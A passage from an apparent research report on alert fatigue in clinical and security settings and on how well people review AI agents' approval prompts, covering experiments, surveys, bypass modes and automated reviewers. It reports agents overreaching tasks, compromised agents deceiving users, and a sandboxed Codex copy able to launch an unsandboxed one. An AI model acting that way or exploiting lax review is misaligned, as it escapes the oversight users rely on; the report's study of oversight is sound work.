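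Most drug alerts are only advice about an order that a trained person has already chosen, so careless overrides may do less damage than an equally high rate of careless approval of AI actions. But the Philadelphia trial suggests that making risky commands very hard to approve will sometimes block an urgent one, such as a repair to a failing system.

A hospital also has more chances to correct a mistake. A pharmacist, a nurse or the patient may notice a wrong dose before it is taken, and staff can watch for a reaction afterwards. Doctors count on these later checks. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) found that doctors at a Saudi hospital overrode 92% of interaction alerts, and the reason they gave most often was that they would monitor the patient as recommended. If a command runs as soon as a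 developer approves it, the developer has no time to catch a mistake before it takes effect.

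## What has alert fatigue done in security operations?

Security analysts, like hospital staff, receive many alerts about harmless events. But attackers try to look harmless, and one who learns which alerts go unread can exploit that.

### How one alert moves through a security operations centre

A security operations centre is a team that watches an organisation's computers and networks for attacks. John Hubbard, writing for the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training organisation, lists its jobs as collecting data, detecting threats, deciding which alerts deserve more work (triage), investigating those that matter, and responding to real attacks. In the *SANS SOC Survey 2025* (Crowley, 2025), a typical centre had about 10 full-time staff, and 79% of centres operated around the clock.

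Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, describe a company whose furniture sales set off alerts. It sold a product called a "drop table", probably a folding side table. "DROP TABLE" is also a command that deletes part of a database, and attackers sometimes enter such commands on a website in the hope that its database will run them. A typical centre would handle one of these sales roughly as follows:

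1. A tool that scans network traffic finds the suspicious words and raises an alert.
2. A central system gathers alerts and logs from many tools, looks for connections between them and assigns priorities.
3. An analyst opens the alert, often with a playbook that lists the steps for alerts of that type. The analyst checks the traffic and finds an order for furniture.
4. The analyst records the alert as harmless and closes it. A real attack would go to an incident responder, who would investigate further and try to contain it.

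The centre couldn't switch the rule off because it might also catch a real attack, so somebody had to look at the furniture orders.

### How many alerts are there, and how many go unread?

The SANS surveys of 2025 and 2026 don't report alert volumes. Many of the figures in circulation come from vendors, who have a reason to make the problem look large. Prophet Security, which sells AI for triage, surveyed security leaders in 2025. Its *6 Key Takeaways from the AI in SOC Survey Report* gives an average of 960 alerts a day, about 40% of which were never investigated. Alerts waited about 56 minutes before anyone looked at them. *The State of AI in the SOC 2025* (2025), a blog's summary of the survey, adds that investigating one alert took over an hour and that 61% of teams admitted ignoring alerts that later proved significant.

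The typical centre receives far fewer alerts than the average. In Prophet Security's next survey, of 250 people, the mean was again close to 1,000 alerts a day but the median was only about 100 (Kohgadai, 2026, *State of AI in the SOC 2026*). A few very large organisations pull the mean up.

Time per alert matters as much as volume. SANS Institute's *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (2026), a summary of a paper sponsored by the vendor TandemTrace, gives the example of an organisation with 4,500 alerts a day. At 10 minutes each, they would take 750 hours, or nearly 94 eight-hour shifts. The median centre's 100 alerts would take about two shifts at that pace, but more than 12 at an hour each, which is more than a team of 10 could cover even if everyone worked every day. The one-hour figure probably applies to alerts that need a real investigation, so the workload depends on how many alerts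 an analyst can safely dismiss at a glance.

In the same paper, Fuchs (2026) writes that nearly half of all alerts go uninvestigated in many organisations. He also cites the 2025 SANS survey for the claim that two-thirds of teams can't keep pace, but that figure isn't in the survey's published report.

Academic figures vary even more. Of the 20 practitioners who answered a survey by Alahmadi and colleagues, 45% received fewer than 5,000 alerts a day, while some at large organisations received over 100,000. These were alerts from individual tools, before a central system combined them into a smaller number for analysts. Some of the disagreement about volume may therefore come from counting alerts at different stages.

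### Most "false positives" are accurate alerts about harmless events

After their survey, Alahmadi and colleagues interviewed 21 staff at seven centres, five of which monitored other organisations for a fee. Most of the centres were in the UK, and the researchers recruited them through professional contacts, so the results may not represent the field.

The 99% in the study's title is one lead analyst's estimate, not a measurement. Survey respondents' figures varied widely. One said 1 alert in 100 was a real threat, while another said 50 in 200.

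Asked what a false positive was, analysts described two situations. Sometimes a tool raises an alert although nothing relevant to security has happened. More often, they said, the tool has correctly found what it was looking for, but there is a legitimate explanation. One interviewee called this a "benign trigger". For example, a rule might correctly report that a computer runs an outdated and vulnerable version of Java, which the company keeps because an old program needs it. At another centre, analysts investigated a surge of unusual network traffic and found that colleagues had installed a new security tool without telling them.

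A more accurate detector would not remove these alerts. To rule them out, analysts need to know about the organisation, such as which software it has chosen to keep or which days its staff work. One analyst had been misled by a customer whose network went quiet every Friday, apparently because Friday wasn't a working day there.

The distinction may also explain why two studies got different results. *Matched and Mismatched SOCs* (Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues, 2019) found that analysts did not consider false positives a major problem, while 14 of the 20 practitioners in the later survey said their tools frequently produced them. Both results could be right if some people count benign triggers as false positives and others don't.

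Most approval prompts for AI agents are also benign triggers. For example, a rule that requires approval for every shell command is working correctly when it pauses a harmless test run.

The interviews also suggest that analysts lose trust in particular tools rather than in all alerts. They had little respect for commercial tools that raised alerts without explaining why, but they trusted alerts from rules they had written, which combined several signs of an attack. If approval fatigue works the same way, someone who has stopped reading most prompts might still pay attention to a few well-explained ones. The interviews can't confirm this, because the researchers recorded what analysts said about alerts and did not test how well analysts handled them.

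### Target, 2013

Attackers entered the network of Target, a large US retailer, on 12 November 2013, using a password stolen from a refrigeration contractor. They took details of 40 million payment cards and personal information on up to 70 million customers. The Senate Commerce Committee's *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014) reconstructs the attack from press reports and expert analyses rather than a forensic investigation.

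On 30 November the attackers installed software to carry the stolen data out of the network. Target's FireEye detection system sent urgent alerts then, and again when the attackers updated the software on 2 and 3 December. Target's antivirus product also detected malicious behaviour on the same server around the end of November. The stolen data began to leave on 2 December, so a quick response to the first alerts could have stopped the theft. Target learned of the breach on 12 December, when the US Department of Justice contacted the company.

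Alert fatigue is a plausible explanation, but the evidence for it is thin. The Senate Commerce Committee staff wrote only that Target's team might have taken the alert for a false positive if the system raised alarms frequently. They did not say how many alerts the team received. The alert's generic name, "malware.binary", also gave the team very little information about the danger.

Divided responsibility may have contributed. According to Alahmadi and colleagues, who cite press reporting, Target's security centre in Bangalore picked up the alert and passed it to the one in Minneapolis, which took no action. FireEye's software could have deleted the malicious files automatically, but Target's staff had turned that feature off. Most centres likewise avoid automatic responses that could disrupt the business if an alert turned out to be wrong.

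### Ireland's health service, 2021

The Health Service Executive (HSE) runs Ireland's public health services. In May 2021 criminals encrypted much of its computer system and demanded a ransom. The HSE's board commissioned an independent review, PwC's *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021), which lists a series of missed warnings:

- **18 March:** An employee opened a malicious spreadsheet attached to an email, which gave the attackers access to one computer.
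- **31 March:** Antivirus software on that computer detected two tools that ransomware groups commonly use. The software was in monitor mode, so it recorded them without blocking them.
- **7 May:** The attackers reached the HSE's servers, and the antivirus software detected one of the tools on six of them.
- **10 May:** A hospital asked its security supplier about similar alerts. The supplier replied that the risk was low because antivirus software had dealt with the threat. In fact, the software had failed to isolate the malicious files.
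- **12 May:** Another hospital asked the HSE about two suspicious network addresses. The HSE found that they belonged to its own servers, but wrongly concluded that the attack had come from the hospital.
- **13 May:** The HSE's security supplier warned of unhandled threats on at least 16 systems, dating back to 7 May. The HSE's security team asked for servers to be restarted.
- **14 May:** At about 1 a.m. the attackers launched the ransomware.

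HSE managers reported that the attack encrypted 80% of the IT environment. Many hospital staff went back to pen and paper, and recovery took more than four months.

One person could have read all the alerts in this timeline in a morning. But PwC found that the HSE had no effective way to monitor and investigate alerts across its systems, and no single person responsible for cybersecurity. About 15 full-time-equivalent staff, including two students, had security roles in an organisation with more than 70,000 devices, and they lacked the right experience. The HSE had too little expertise to understand the alerts of 7 May, according to the review, as quoted in The Irish Times.

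Staff responded to the supplier's emails by running a scan one day and requesting restarts the next. They had noticed the warnings but chose remedies that were far too weak. Fatigue doesn't explain that choice, and fewer alerts would not have helped them.

Ireland's Department of Health fared better against the same attackers. Its security supplier warned it on 13 May, and the department called in the national cybersecurity agency and a specialist company, which installed stronger monitoring software on most of its systems that day. These steps blocked the ransomware on the vast majority of its systems. The clear warning helped, but the speed of the department's response suggests that the outcome also depends heavily on having someone ready to act.

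A lack of authority can also delay a response. An analyst at an outsourced centre told Alahmadi and colleagues that his team could notify customers about an attack but could not shut down a connection itself.

The user who started an AI agent's task is usually responsible for answering its approval prompts and has the authority to deny the action. When this review fails, fatigue is therefore a more likely cause than it was in Ireland. The Irish problems could return if a company sends prompts from many agents to a shared queue that no specific person has to clear.

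### How centres reduce the number of alerts

Analysts regularly review their rules and suppress the noisy ones. This works well for an alert with a known and permanent explanation. But if a company suppresses alerts about outdated Java without updating it, an attacker could still exploit it, and the company would have one less warning.

Centres can also raise the threshold for an alert, for example from 10 failed logins to 50. An attacker who stops at 40 will then go unnoticed. Crowley (2026), in *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights*, points out that some attackers know how to stay below the threshold, and recommends threat hunting, in which analysts search for intruders without waiting for an alert. Hunting takes skilled staff and time, which an overloaded centre lacks. In the survey, 63% of respondents said evidence from hunting triggered a response, compared with 86% for alerts from software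 on computers and other devices.

Automatic closure removes alerts that appear to need no action, such as those for malware that antivirus software has already deleted. The Irish hospital's experience shows the danger, although the reassurance it received on 10 May came from a supplier rather than a program. The malicious files were still there, and four days later the hospital was among those hit by the ransomware. Even if the files had been deleted, that would not have shown how the attackers had got in or what else they had reached.

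If a program wrongly blocks a payment system, people complain within minutes, but if it wrongly closes an alert, nobody may notice for months. Security operations centres therefore have more reason to fear a wrong block than a wrong closure, even when the closure does more damage.

Outsourcing lets a security team add analysts without hiring them. In the 2025 SANS survey, 41% of those who answered the question (183 of 443) outsourced at least some of their triage. But outside analysts know only as much about a customer's systems as the customer shares. An engineer at one outsourced centre told Alahmadi and colleagues that most analysts were afraid not to report an alert, so they sent customers many alerts to be safe. The customer may then have a second queue of alerts to read.

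### AI agents that triage alerts

Many security operations centres now use AI to gather evidence about an alert, judge how serious it is and sometimes close it. In Prophet Security's 2026 survey, 40% of respondents had AI running in their centre and another 56% were testing or evaluating it. Kohgadai reports that 72% of the teams using AI had cut investigation time by at least a quarter. Of the teams that built their own AI tools, 46% had since scrapped or replaced them, though Prophet Security sells a ready-made alternative and so benefits from this result.

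None of those figures measures accuracy. Research on the subject has grown quickly, and a 2026 review, *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, covers 119 publications. But Giarimpampa, Meier and colleagues (2025) found in *Exploring the Role of Artificial Intelligence in Enhancing Security Operations* that the field relies too heavily on proprietary datasets, which makes it hard for outsiders to check or compare results.

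When real attacks are rare, an accuracy percentage is as poor a guide as an approval rate. A buyer needs to know what share of real attacks the AI catches and how many harmless alerts it still passes to people.

The AI should also be compared with the people it would replace, who make mistakes too. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) showed 12 employees of one security centre real alerts from their own workplace. According to the abstract, the employees correctly separated real problems from false ones in 83% of cases but could rarely justify their decisions correctly. The 83% is a rough baseline because there were only 12 participants. The weak justifications are a concern if the same people must check an AI's reasoning, because they may struggle to say what is wrong with a plausible explanation.

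Rechecking a sample of the alerts that an AI has closed is a slow way to measure how many real ones it misses. Suppose a centre receives 100 alerts a day, one of them real, and its AI catches 90% of the real ones. Over a year the AI will miss about 36 real alerts among the roughly 36,000 it closes, or 1 in 1,000. An analyst who rechecks 10 closed alerts a day will find three or four of these misses in a year. If the catch rate were 95%, the analyst would find about two, so even after a year of daily checks the centre could hardly tell which rate it had. Staged attacks would let the centre measure the catch rate much sooner, provided they resembled real ones.

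Many centres haven't decided what people should check. In the 2026 SANS survey of 444 practitioners, 79% used AI or machine-learning tools but only 36% had made them part of a defined workflow. Crowley says most of the others use AI individually, without consistent validation, and warns of confident, well-presented output that nobody has the expertise to challenge. Respondents to the 2025 survey gave generative language tools a satisfaction score of 2 out of 4, among the lowest for any technology.

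There is little sign so far that AI has replaced security analysts. Crowley expects more demand for generalists with strong AI skills but found that hiring data did not yet show it. Practitioners still named a lack of skilled staff as their biggest challenge. Some centres could still be shrinking by leaving vacancies open, since security leaders also reported headcount limits and hiring freezes. A SANS instructor quoted in the 2025 survey feared that managers would use AI as a shortcut to fill staffing gaps instead of investing in people. Any centre that did so would have fewer analysts to recheck the alerts its AI had closed.

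## How well do people catch an agent's dangerous actions?

Hospital and security alerts differ from approval prompts in many ways, so they are only indirect evidence about how well people review an agent. Three experiments published between August and November 2026 tested approval directly by mixing harmful actions with harmless ones and recording which ones people stopped. Catch rates for the harmful actions ranged from 13.6% to 76%.

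### One dangerous command in a coding session

The lowest rate comes from the largest experiment. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company for a coding study, and they worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm. The testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation, but not which behaviour it measured.

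Anthropic then compared their answers with its automated reviewer's decisions on the same commands. It published four of the counts in this table (143, 937, 800 and 6), and the others follow by subtraction.

| | Automated reviewer blocked | Automated reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester denied | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and the automated reviewer stopped 89.0%. Of the 116 dangerous commands the automated reviewer allowed, the testers stopped 6, or 5%. Using both checks would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%, assuming the testers reviewed no more carefully than they did in the experiment.

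The testers' catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, but this decline explains few of the misses. At the early rate, the 1,053 testers would have caught about 179 commands instead of 143. By this estimate, fatigue within the session accounts for about 36 of the 910 misses, or 4%. Even after 50 prompts, when testers missed about 95 commands in 100, they would still have missed about 83 in 100 at the early rate.

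Shorter sessions or more breaks would therefore have helped only a little. Some testers may already have had a habit of clicking "Yes" from earlier work, and others may not have understood the command or cared what it did. The early rate may also include some habituation, which can begin after very few prompts. It is also not certain that fatigue caused the decline. Anthropic doesn't explain how it chose when to change the prompt, and the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been less careful from the start.

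The test environment makes the 13.6% hard to apply to real work. A command that would destroy a company's project does little damage on a machine set up for a study, so some testers may have correctly judged that they had nothing to lose. On the other hand, a dangerous command in the middle of routine work should be fairly easy to notice.

More detail about the testers would also help. Anthropic calls them "professional testers" in its text and "paid developers" in its chart, which the programmer Simon Willison (2026) describes on his weblog. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands they denied, or how many its automated reviewer blocked in the same sessions. It also had a commercial interest in the result, which it published when it made automated review the default. Willison found it easy to believe that automated review is better than constant approval, but he pointed out that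 11% of the dangerous commands would still have run.

Anthropic's data from real use show a similar but less dramatic pattern. The company examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and had an AI model grade the harm in each. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of sessions with automated review. But users chose their own settings, so those who approved actions manually may have been doing riskier work. The flagged sessions are also not a random sample.

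None of this shows that a careful person would do worse than the automated reviewer. In March 2026 Anthropic wrote that switching to it was "arguably a regression" for someone who approves every action carefully. At the time, the reviewer missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions collected from real sessions, so a person would have had to catch more than 83% of them to beat it. No group in the three experiments reached that level, but none of the groups were experts protecting their own systems.

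### Everyday actions that went beyond the task

People did much better in an experiment in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The 113 participants, US adults who did not work in the software industry, supervised an imaginary assistant through a day of email, travel and errands. Eleven of its 18 actions, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport, were necessary for its assigned tasks. The other seven were overreach, meaning they went beyond those tasks. For example, the assistant tried to read private messages, delete an old timesheet and buy a $25 airport lounge pass.

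Yan compared three ways of controlling the assistant:

- **Per-action approval:** 34 people answered a prompt for every action.
- **Automated review with escalation:** An AI model allowed eight actions and sent the other ten, including all seven cases of overreach, to the 44 people in this group.
- **Standing rules:** 35 people first chose "do it automatically", "ask me first" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information. Their rules then decided which actions ran, which were blocked and which led to a prompt.

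With per-action approval, people blocked 59.6% of the overreach and allowed 94.1% of the necessary actions. With automated review, people blocked 53.9% of the overreach. The AI model sent every case of overreach to a person, so people made all of those decisions in both groups, and the lower rate doesn't mean that the model judged worse than they did. The second group had fewer prompts, and 70% of them concerned overreach, compared with 39% in the first group. Theories of fatigue and rare targets predict that this should have helped, but the second group's catch rate was no higher.

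Standing rules did worst, blocking about 40% of the overreach. After statistical adjustment, they blocked 20 percentage points less than per-action approval did (95% confidence interval 8 to 32 points). The main reason is that people chose "ask me first" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most of the overreach came back to them as prompts. They approved 133 of those 199 prompts (67%), while people with per-action approval approved 40% of the same kinds of action.

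Some of that gap could be a selection effect. People who chose "never" for a kind of action saw no prompts about it, which removed some of the most cautious decisions from the count. But selection can't explain the whole gap. The "never" rules blocked 31 cases of overreach, and even if we count all 31 as denied prompts, people still approved 133 of 230, or 58%.

Yan's data don't show why people became more permissive after writing rules, though setting limits may have made them feel that they had already dealt with the risky part. They also often went against their own earlier views. Before the simulated day, participants had answered questions about similar situations. They later received 56 prompts for actions they had said the assistant should "never" take, and they approved 24 of them.

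Yan recruited some of the standing-rules group after random assignment had ended, which could have biased the comparison. The result was similar among the 94 people recruited while assignment was still random, with a gap of 25 points. The simulation was also short and used no real money or accounts, so it can't show what people would do after months of using an assistant.

### Why people caught 59.6% in one experiment and 13.6% in another

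The third experiment helps explain the difference because it varied what the prompt contained. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, 80 volunteers each made 12 decisions about an agent that handled email, documents and purchases. Half the actions broke a restriction set by the user. For instance, one user wanted an auditor to receive only summary totals, but the agent asked to send a file built from the raw invoices. The recipient and file name looked fine.

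Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of prompt. The first gave only a short description of the action, and the second added its exact details, such as the file and recipient. The third also included the user's original instructions and a log of everything the agent had done. The fourth contained the same facts as the third but connected them to state the consequence, for example that the attachment came from raw invoice rows.

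| Experiment and prompt | How often harmful actions appeared | Catch rate | Harmless or necessary actions denied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, coding command | Once per session | 13.6% | Not published |
| Yan, per-action approval | 39% of prompts | 59.6% | 5.9% |
| *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, short description | 50% of prompts | 45.0% | 8.3% |
| Same experiment, exact details | 50% of prompts | 56.7% | 10.0% |
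| Same experiment, instructions and full log | 50% of prompts | 67.5% | 12.5% |
| Same experiment, consequence stated | 50% of prompts | 75.8% | 14.2% |

Dangerous commands were much rarer in Anthropic's test than overreach was in Yan's. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command in a session that could include more than 50 harmless ones, while Yan's participants saw overreach in more than a third of their prompts. Frequent overreach may have kept Yan's participants alert, since people who have just denied one action have good reason to look closely at the next.

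Signal detection theory gives a rough idea of how much prevalence could explain. Yan's per-action group denied 59.6% of the overreach and 5.9% of the necessary actions, which gives a sensitivity of:

d′ = 0.24 − (−1.56) = 1.80

The rarity of dangerous commands could explain the whole gap only if Anthropic's testers hardly ever clicked "No". If rarity made them less willing to deny commands but no worse at telling dangerous ones from harmless ones, they would have had to deny only about 0.2% of harmless prompts for their catch rate to fall to 13.6%. Claude Code's users deny about 3% of all prompts. If the testers had denied harmless prompts at that rate, they would have caught about 47% of the dangerous commands. People with nothing at stake might click "No" that rarely, and Anthropic could settle the question by publishing how often the testers denied harmless commands.

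**Wording** probably mattered too. Yan's prompts described actions in plain English, such as "Read your private messages", which is easier to judge than a shell command can be. In the November experiment, people caught 45% of harmful actions with the least informative prompt and 76% with the most informative one. They also got better at telling harmful actions from harmless ones (d′ rose from about 1.26 to 1.77), so they weren't just denying more of everything. The benefit of stating the consequence is uncertain, because it reduced approvals of harmful actions by an estimated 8 points compared with the full log, with a 95% interval from a 20-point reduction to a 4-point increase.

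People also took longer to decide with the better prompts. The median was 16 seconds with the short description, 39 with the full log and 33 with the consequence stated.

Uninformative prompts also cause harm outside experiments. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and found that prompts that didn't explain an action's effects had contributed to the damage in 31 of them. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine but lets the agent run whatever the script contains. In 80 of the reports, the user had set the agent to approve actions automatically, so no one reviewed them.

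**Session length** is a weaker explanation. Yan's participants answered at most 18 prompts in a study that took about 11 minutes, so they had less time to get tired. But Anthropic's testers caught only about 17% even early in their sessions.

The experiments also use different definitions of a mistake. Yan labelled an action as overreach if the task didn't require it, even if many people would have welcomed it. With per-action approval, 88% of participants let the assistant call the airport to confirm their flight, which would do little harm. Only 21% let it announce their trip in a public post, and about a third approved each of the other five actions. Excluding the airport call would raise the catch rate from 59.6% to 68%.

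This widens the gap between the two experiments but also suggests a reason for it. Someone can refuse a public post because they dislike posting, without noticing that the assistant has gone beyond its instructions. Developers don't usually have such preferences about shell commands, so to stop a dangerous one they have to understand what it would do.

### How developers say they decide

Surveys can show how carefully people say they read permission requests, but not how often they catch dangerous actions. *Let the Agent Do It?* interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 107 others. Of those surveyed, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed and 21% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time.

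Most respondents said they paid more attention to riskier requests. About 77% checked requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully, and 64% did so when a request was unexpected. They were more willing to approve actions that only read data, stayed within a limited area or ran in an isolated environment, and 67% were less likely to approve an action that seemed unrelated to what they had asked for.

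These rules are sensible and would save a lot of time if people could apply them reliably, but a reviewer has to read at least part of a prompt to notice that it is unusual. About a third of the respondents said they checked the named file, and a quarter focused on the command or title. Someone who looked only at the file name would have approved the invoice attachment.

Time pressure weakens the rules further. One interviewee said that careful approval defeated the purpose of a fast agent "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". Another said they had three hours to deliver some work and decided not to read anything the agent wrote. For this reason, *Let the Agent Do It?* warns developers of permission systems not to treat repeated approvals as a sign of what users want.

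Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was similar, at 61%, among those who reviewed code carefully. The share who often approved a particular type of action this way ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected services, so developers seemed somewhat more careful with secrets.

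Developers who knew about the risks were not more careful about approving actions. Among those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers who worked on safety-critical systems also reported reviewing six of the seven types of action less closely than other developers did. Neither result shows that knowledge makes people careless, since developers who approve a lot of actions may have more chances to see one go wrong.

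Developers who inspected the exact changes to their code were less likely to approve four types of action, including destructive commands and access to secrets, without a close look. Wu and colleagues suggest that a list of changes gives people something concrete to check before they approve.

Many developers also find supervision hard. Although 83% said agents reduced their workload, 63% rated at least five of ten supervision tasks as very or extremely demanding. The most demanding task was understanding and reviewing code they hadn't written. People who found approval requests and other interruptions more demanding were somewhat more likely to say they accepted code they didn't fully understand.

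Approving an action "without close review" isn't necessarily careless, and Wu and colleagues treat these answers as reported habits, not mistakes. They also didn't ask about allow rules, which affect how many routine prompts a person sees.

More generally, people answering surveys may not know how well they are reviewing. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) observed 36 people working with a coding agent that sometimes wrote faulty code. The participants readily noticed faults that made a check fail, but often missed silent ones while feeling highly confident. Yan's participants likewise reported a strong sense of control under all three designs, including the one that let most of the overreach through. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) had 303 people work with agents that an attacker had secretly compromised, and only 8.6% noticed the deception.

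### Why a high approval rate does not prove inattention

Claude Code users approved 93% of prompts according to Anthropic's March 2026 figure, and 97% according to its August figure. Anthropic accepts that most of the actions were probably safe, but argues that such a high rate suggests many people approve prompts without reading them.

The approval rate does limit how many dangerous actions people can have stopped. If they deny 3 prompts in 100, they can't have stopped more than 3 dangerous actions in 100 prompts, so:

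catch rate ≤ share of prompts denied / prevalence

If 10% of the actions were dangerous, the 97% approval rate would be alarming, because people could have caught at most 30% of the dangerous ones. If 1% were dangerous, they could have caught anywhere from none to all of them. Anthropic hasn't published what share of actions are dangerous for ordinary users, but it is probably low.

A reviewer can also approve nearly everything without getting tired or bored. OpenAI's automated reviewer for Codex approves about 99% of the actions it checks, according to Trębacz and colleagues, so a high approval rate alone doesn't show that a reviewer has stopped reading the actions.

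The rise from 93% to 97% is just as ambiguous. People may have become less careful, or agents may have proposed fewer bad actions. The mix of users may also have changed, since Anthropic introduced automated review in March and some people stopped approving actions by hand.

*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' pull requests, covering 11,429 reviews. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines. The typical pull request did not get smaller, and approval of human-written changes fell in the same projects over the same period. Agents' code might still have improved in ways that size doesn't capture, but the drop in comments makes declining scrutiny more likely. The study also suggests that habits can build up over many reviews, which a single-session experiment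 would miss.

Anthropic supports its argument by noting that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents but only 3% of its requests for single actions. This is good evidence that they don't click "Yes" to everything. A plan is relatively easy to judge because it is written in ordinary language and arrives when the user has just set the task.

But people would reject more plans than actions even if they read both with equal care. Some users reject a plan only because they want a different design. And once a user has rejected a bad plan and accepted a better one, most of the actions that follow should be ones they want.

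A company could measure its own catch rate by occasionally replacing the text of a prompt with a dangerous command that can't run, as Anthropic did. Even a small test would reveal a serious problem. If 100 employees each saw one such prompt and 14 denied it, the true catch rate would probably be between about 8% and 22%. The employees would be working on their own projects, so the test would also show whether people are more careful when the damage would be theirs.

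## How have users and companies removed approval from their agents?

Many users used bypass modes and allow rules to stop approving most of their agents' actions before any vendor changed a default. In March and April 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI added automated reviewers as an alternative. By the end of September, Anthropic had made its reviewer the default for Claude Code users on every plan.

### Bypass modes and broad allow rules

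When Anthropic announced the new default, it reported that by June 2026 a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in bypass mode, and 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written an allow rule for shell commands. That second share was growing by about one percentage point a week.

Narrow allow rules can be harmless, but many of these were broad. Anthropic found that 5% of users allowed any shell command, and another 43% had a rule for an interpreter, a program that runs whatever code it receives. A single line of Python can delete a folder or upload a file, so a rule that allows every command starting with `python` permits much more than the use of one tool. Anthropic's wording leaves it unclear whether these are percentages of all command-line users or only of those who had written rules. If they are percentages of all users, nearly everyone who wrote a rule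 had in effect allowed everything. If they are percentages of rule writers, about half of them had, or 24% of all command-line users.

Anthropic also reports that 62% of users had used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. This is weaker evidence that users have given up review, because it includes both people who silenced prompts for one test command and people who never see a prompt.

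OpenAI's staff had developed the same habits. Trębacz and colleagues describe users who switched to full access, and "a sizable minority" who allowed all commands beginning with `python`. One person's settings always allowed `codex exec --yolo`, so their sandboxed copy of Codex could start a second copy with no sandbox and no approval prompts.

Both companies were promoting automated review, but they looked at the settings people had chosen, which are better evidence than people's own reports of how carefully they read.

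### Lost oversight, or a different method?

Someone who turns off approval prompts may still supervise the agent by interrupting it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, published in February 2026, a month before auto mode, compared Claude Code users by how many sessions they had completed. Those with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. But more experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work before the agent stops), compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions.

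Anthropic concluded that experienced users had moved from approving each action to watching and stepping in when something went wrong, which didn't necessarily mean they were giving up oversight.

But a new user can stop the agent by answering "No" to a prompt, without interrupting it, so the rise in interruptions might only replace the denials users no longer give. To test this roughly, suppose each turn under manual approval brings two prompts and users deny 7% of them, in line with the approval rate Anthropic published in March.

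| Per 100 turns | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Turns with manual approval | 80 | 60 |
| Actions denied at a prompt | 11 | 8 |
| Interruptions | 5 | 9 |
| Total times the user stopped the agent | 16 | 17 |

With four prompts per turn, the totals would be 27 and 26, so people may have stopped the agent about as often as before, but with more of those stops coming after it had started to act. The calculation assumes that Anthropic didn't count denials as interruptions and that experienced users who still saw prompts denied them at the same rate. Even so, it gives some support to the idea that people changed how they stopped the agent.

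It is much less clear whether the new method protects people equally well. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by cause. Most often, in 32% of cases, users were supplying missing technical context or corrections. In another 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Users also interrupted because they had already received enough help (7%), wanted to do the next step themselves (7%) or had changed their minds about what they wanted (5%). Some of the corrections may have prevented harm, but most interruptions seem to have been about getting the work right. A user who notices that an agent has misunderstood a design may still miss a command that exposes a password.

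The comparison also mixes experience with other differences between users. It included only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time of publication must have averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have wanted more autonomy for their agents from the start. Anthropic would need to follow the same users over time to show that experience changes users' behavior.

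People can also stay involved in the work and still defer to the agent. In Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), 50 professional analysts used Claude Code for a realistic statistical analysis that involved several judgement calls. The researchers randomly assigned which option the agent would favour, and the analysts chose that option 86% of the time. If there were two options, analysts who ignored the agent would have matched it about half the time. Each judgement call had more than one reasonable answer, so deferring did not mean making a mistake. But the result weakens the assumption that an expert who takes part in the work will give an independent opinion.

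A user who moves from manual approval to auto mode may lose some of the agent's own questions along with the approval prompts. In the February study, Claude stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic called these stops an important kind of oversight and encouraged other developers to train their models to make them. But auto mode now nudges Claude to keep working without clarifying questions unless the user's request depends on them, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*.

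### How automated review went from an option to the default

Claude Code originally prompted users to approve every file write and shell command. This table shows how Anthropic and OpenAI introduced automated review in 2026.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 24 March | Anthropic releases auto mode as a research preview on its Team plan |
| Late April | OpenAI releases Auto-review as an option in Codex |
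| 18–22 May | Anthropic adds auto mode to its Pro plan for individuals |
| 1–5 June | Anthropic lets customers on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms opt in |
| 10 July | Auto mode becomes generally available to all Claude Code users |
| 14 August | Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code on individual and Team plans |
| 25–28 September | The default spreads to interactive terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan and provider |
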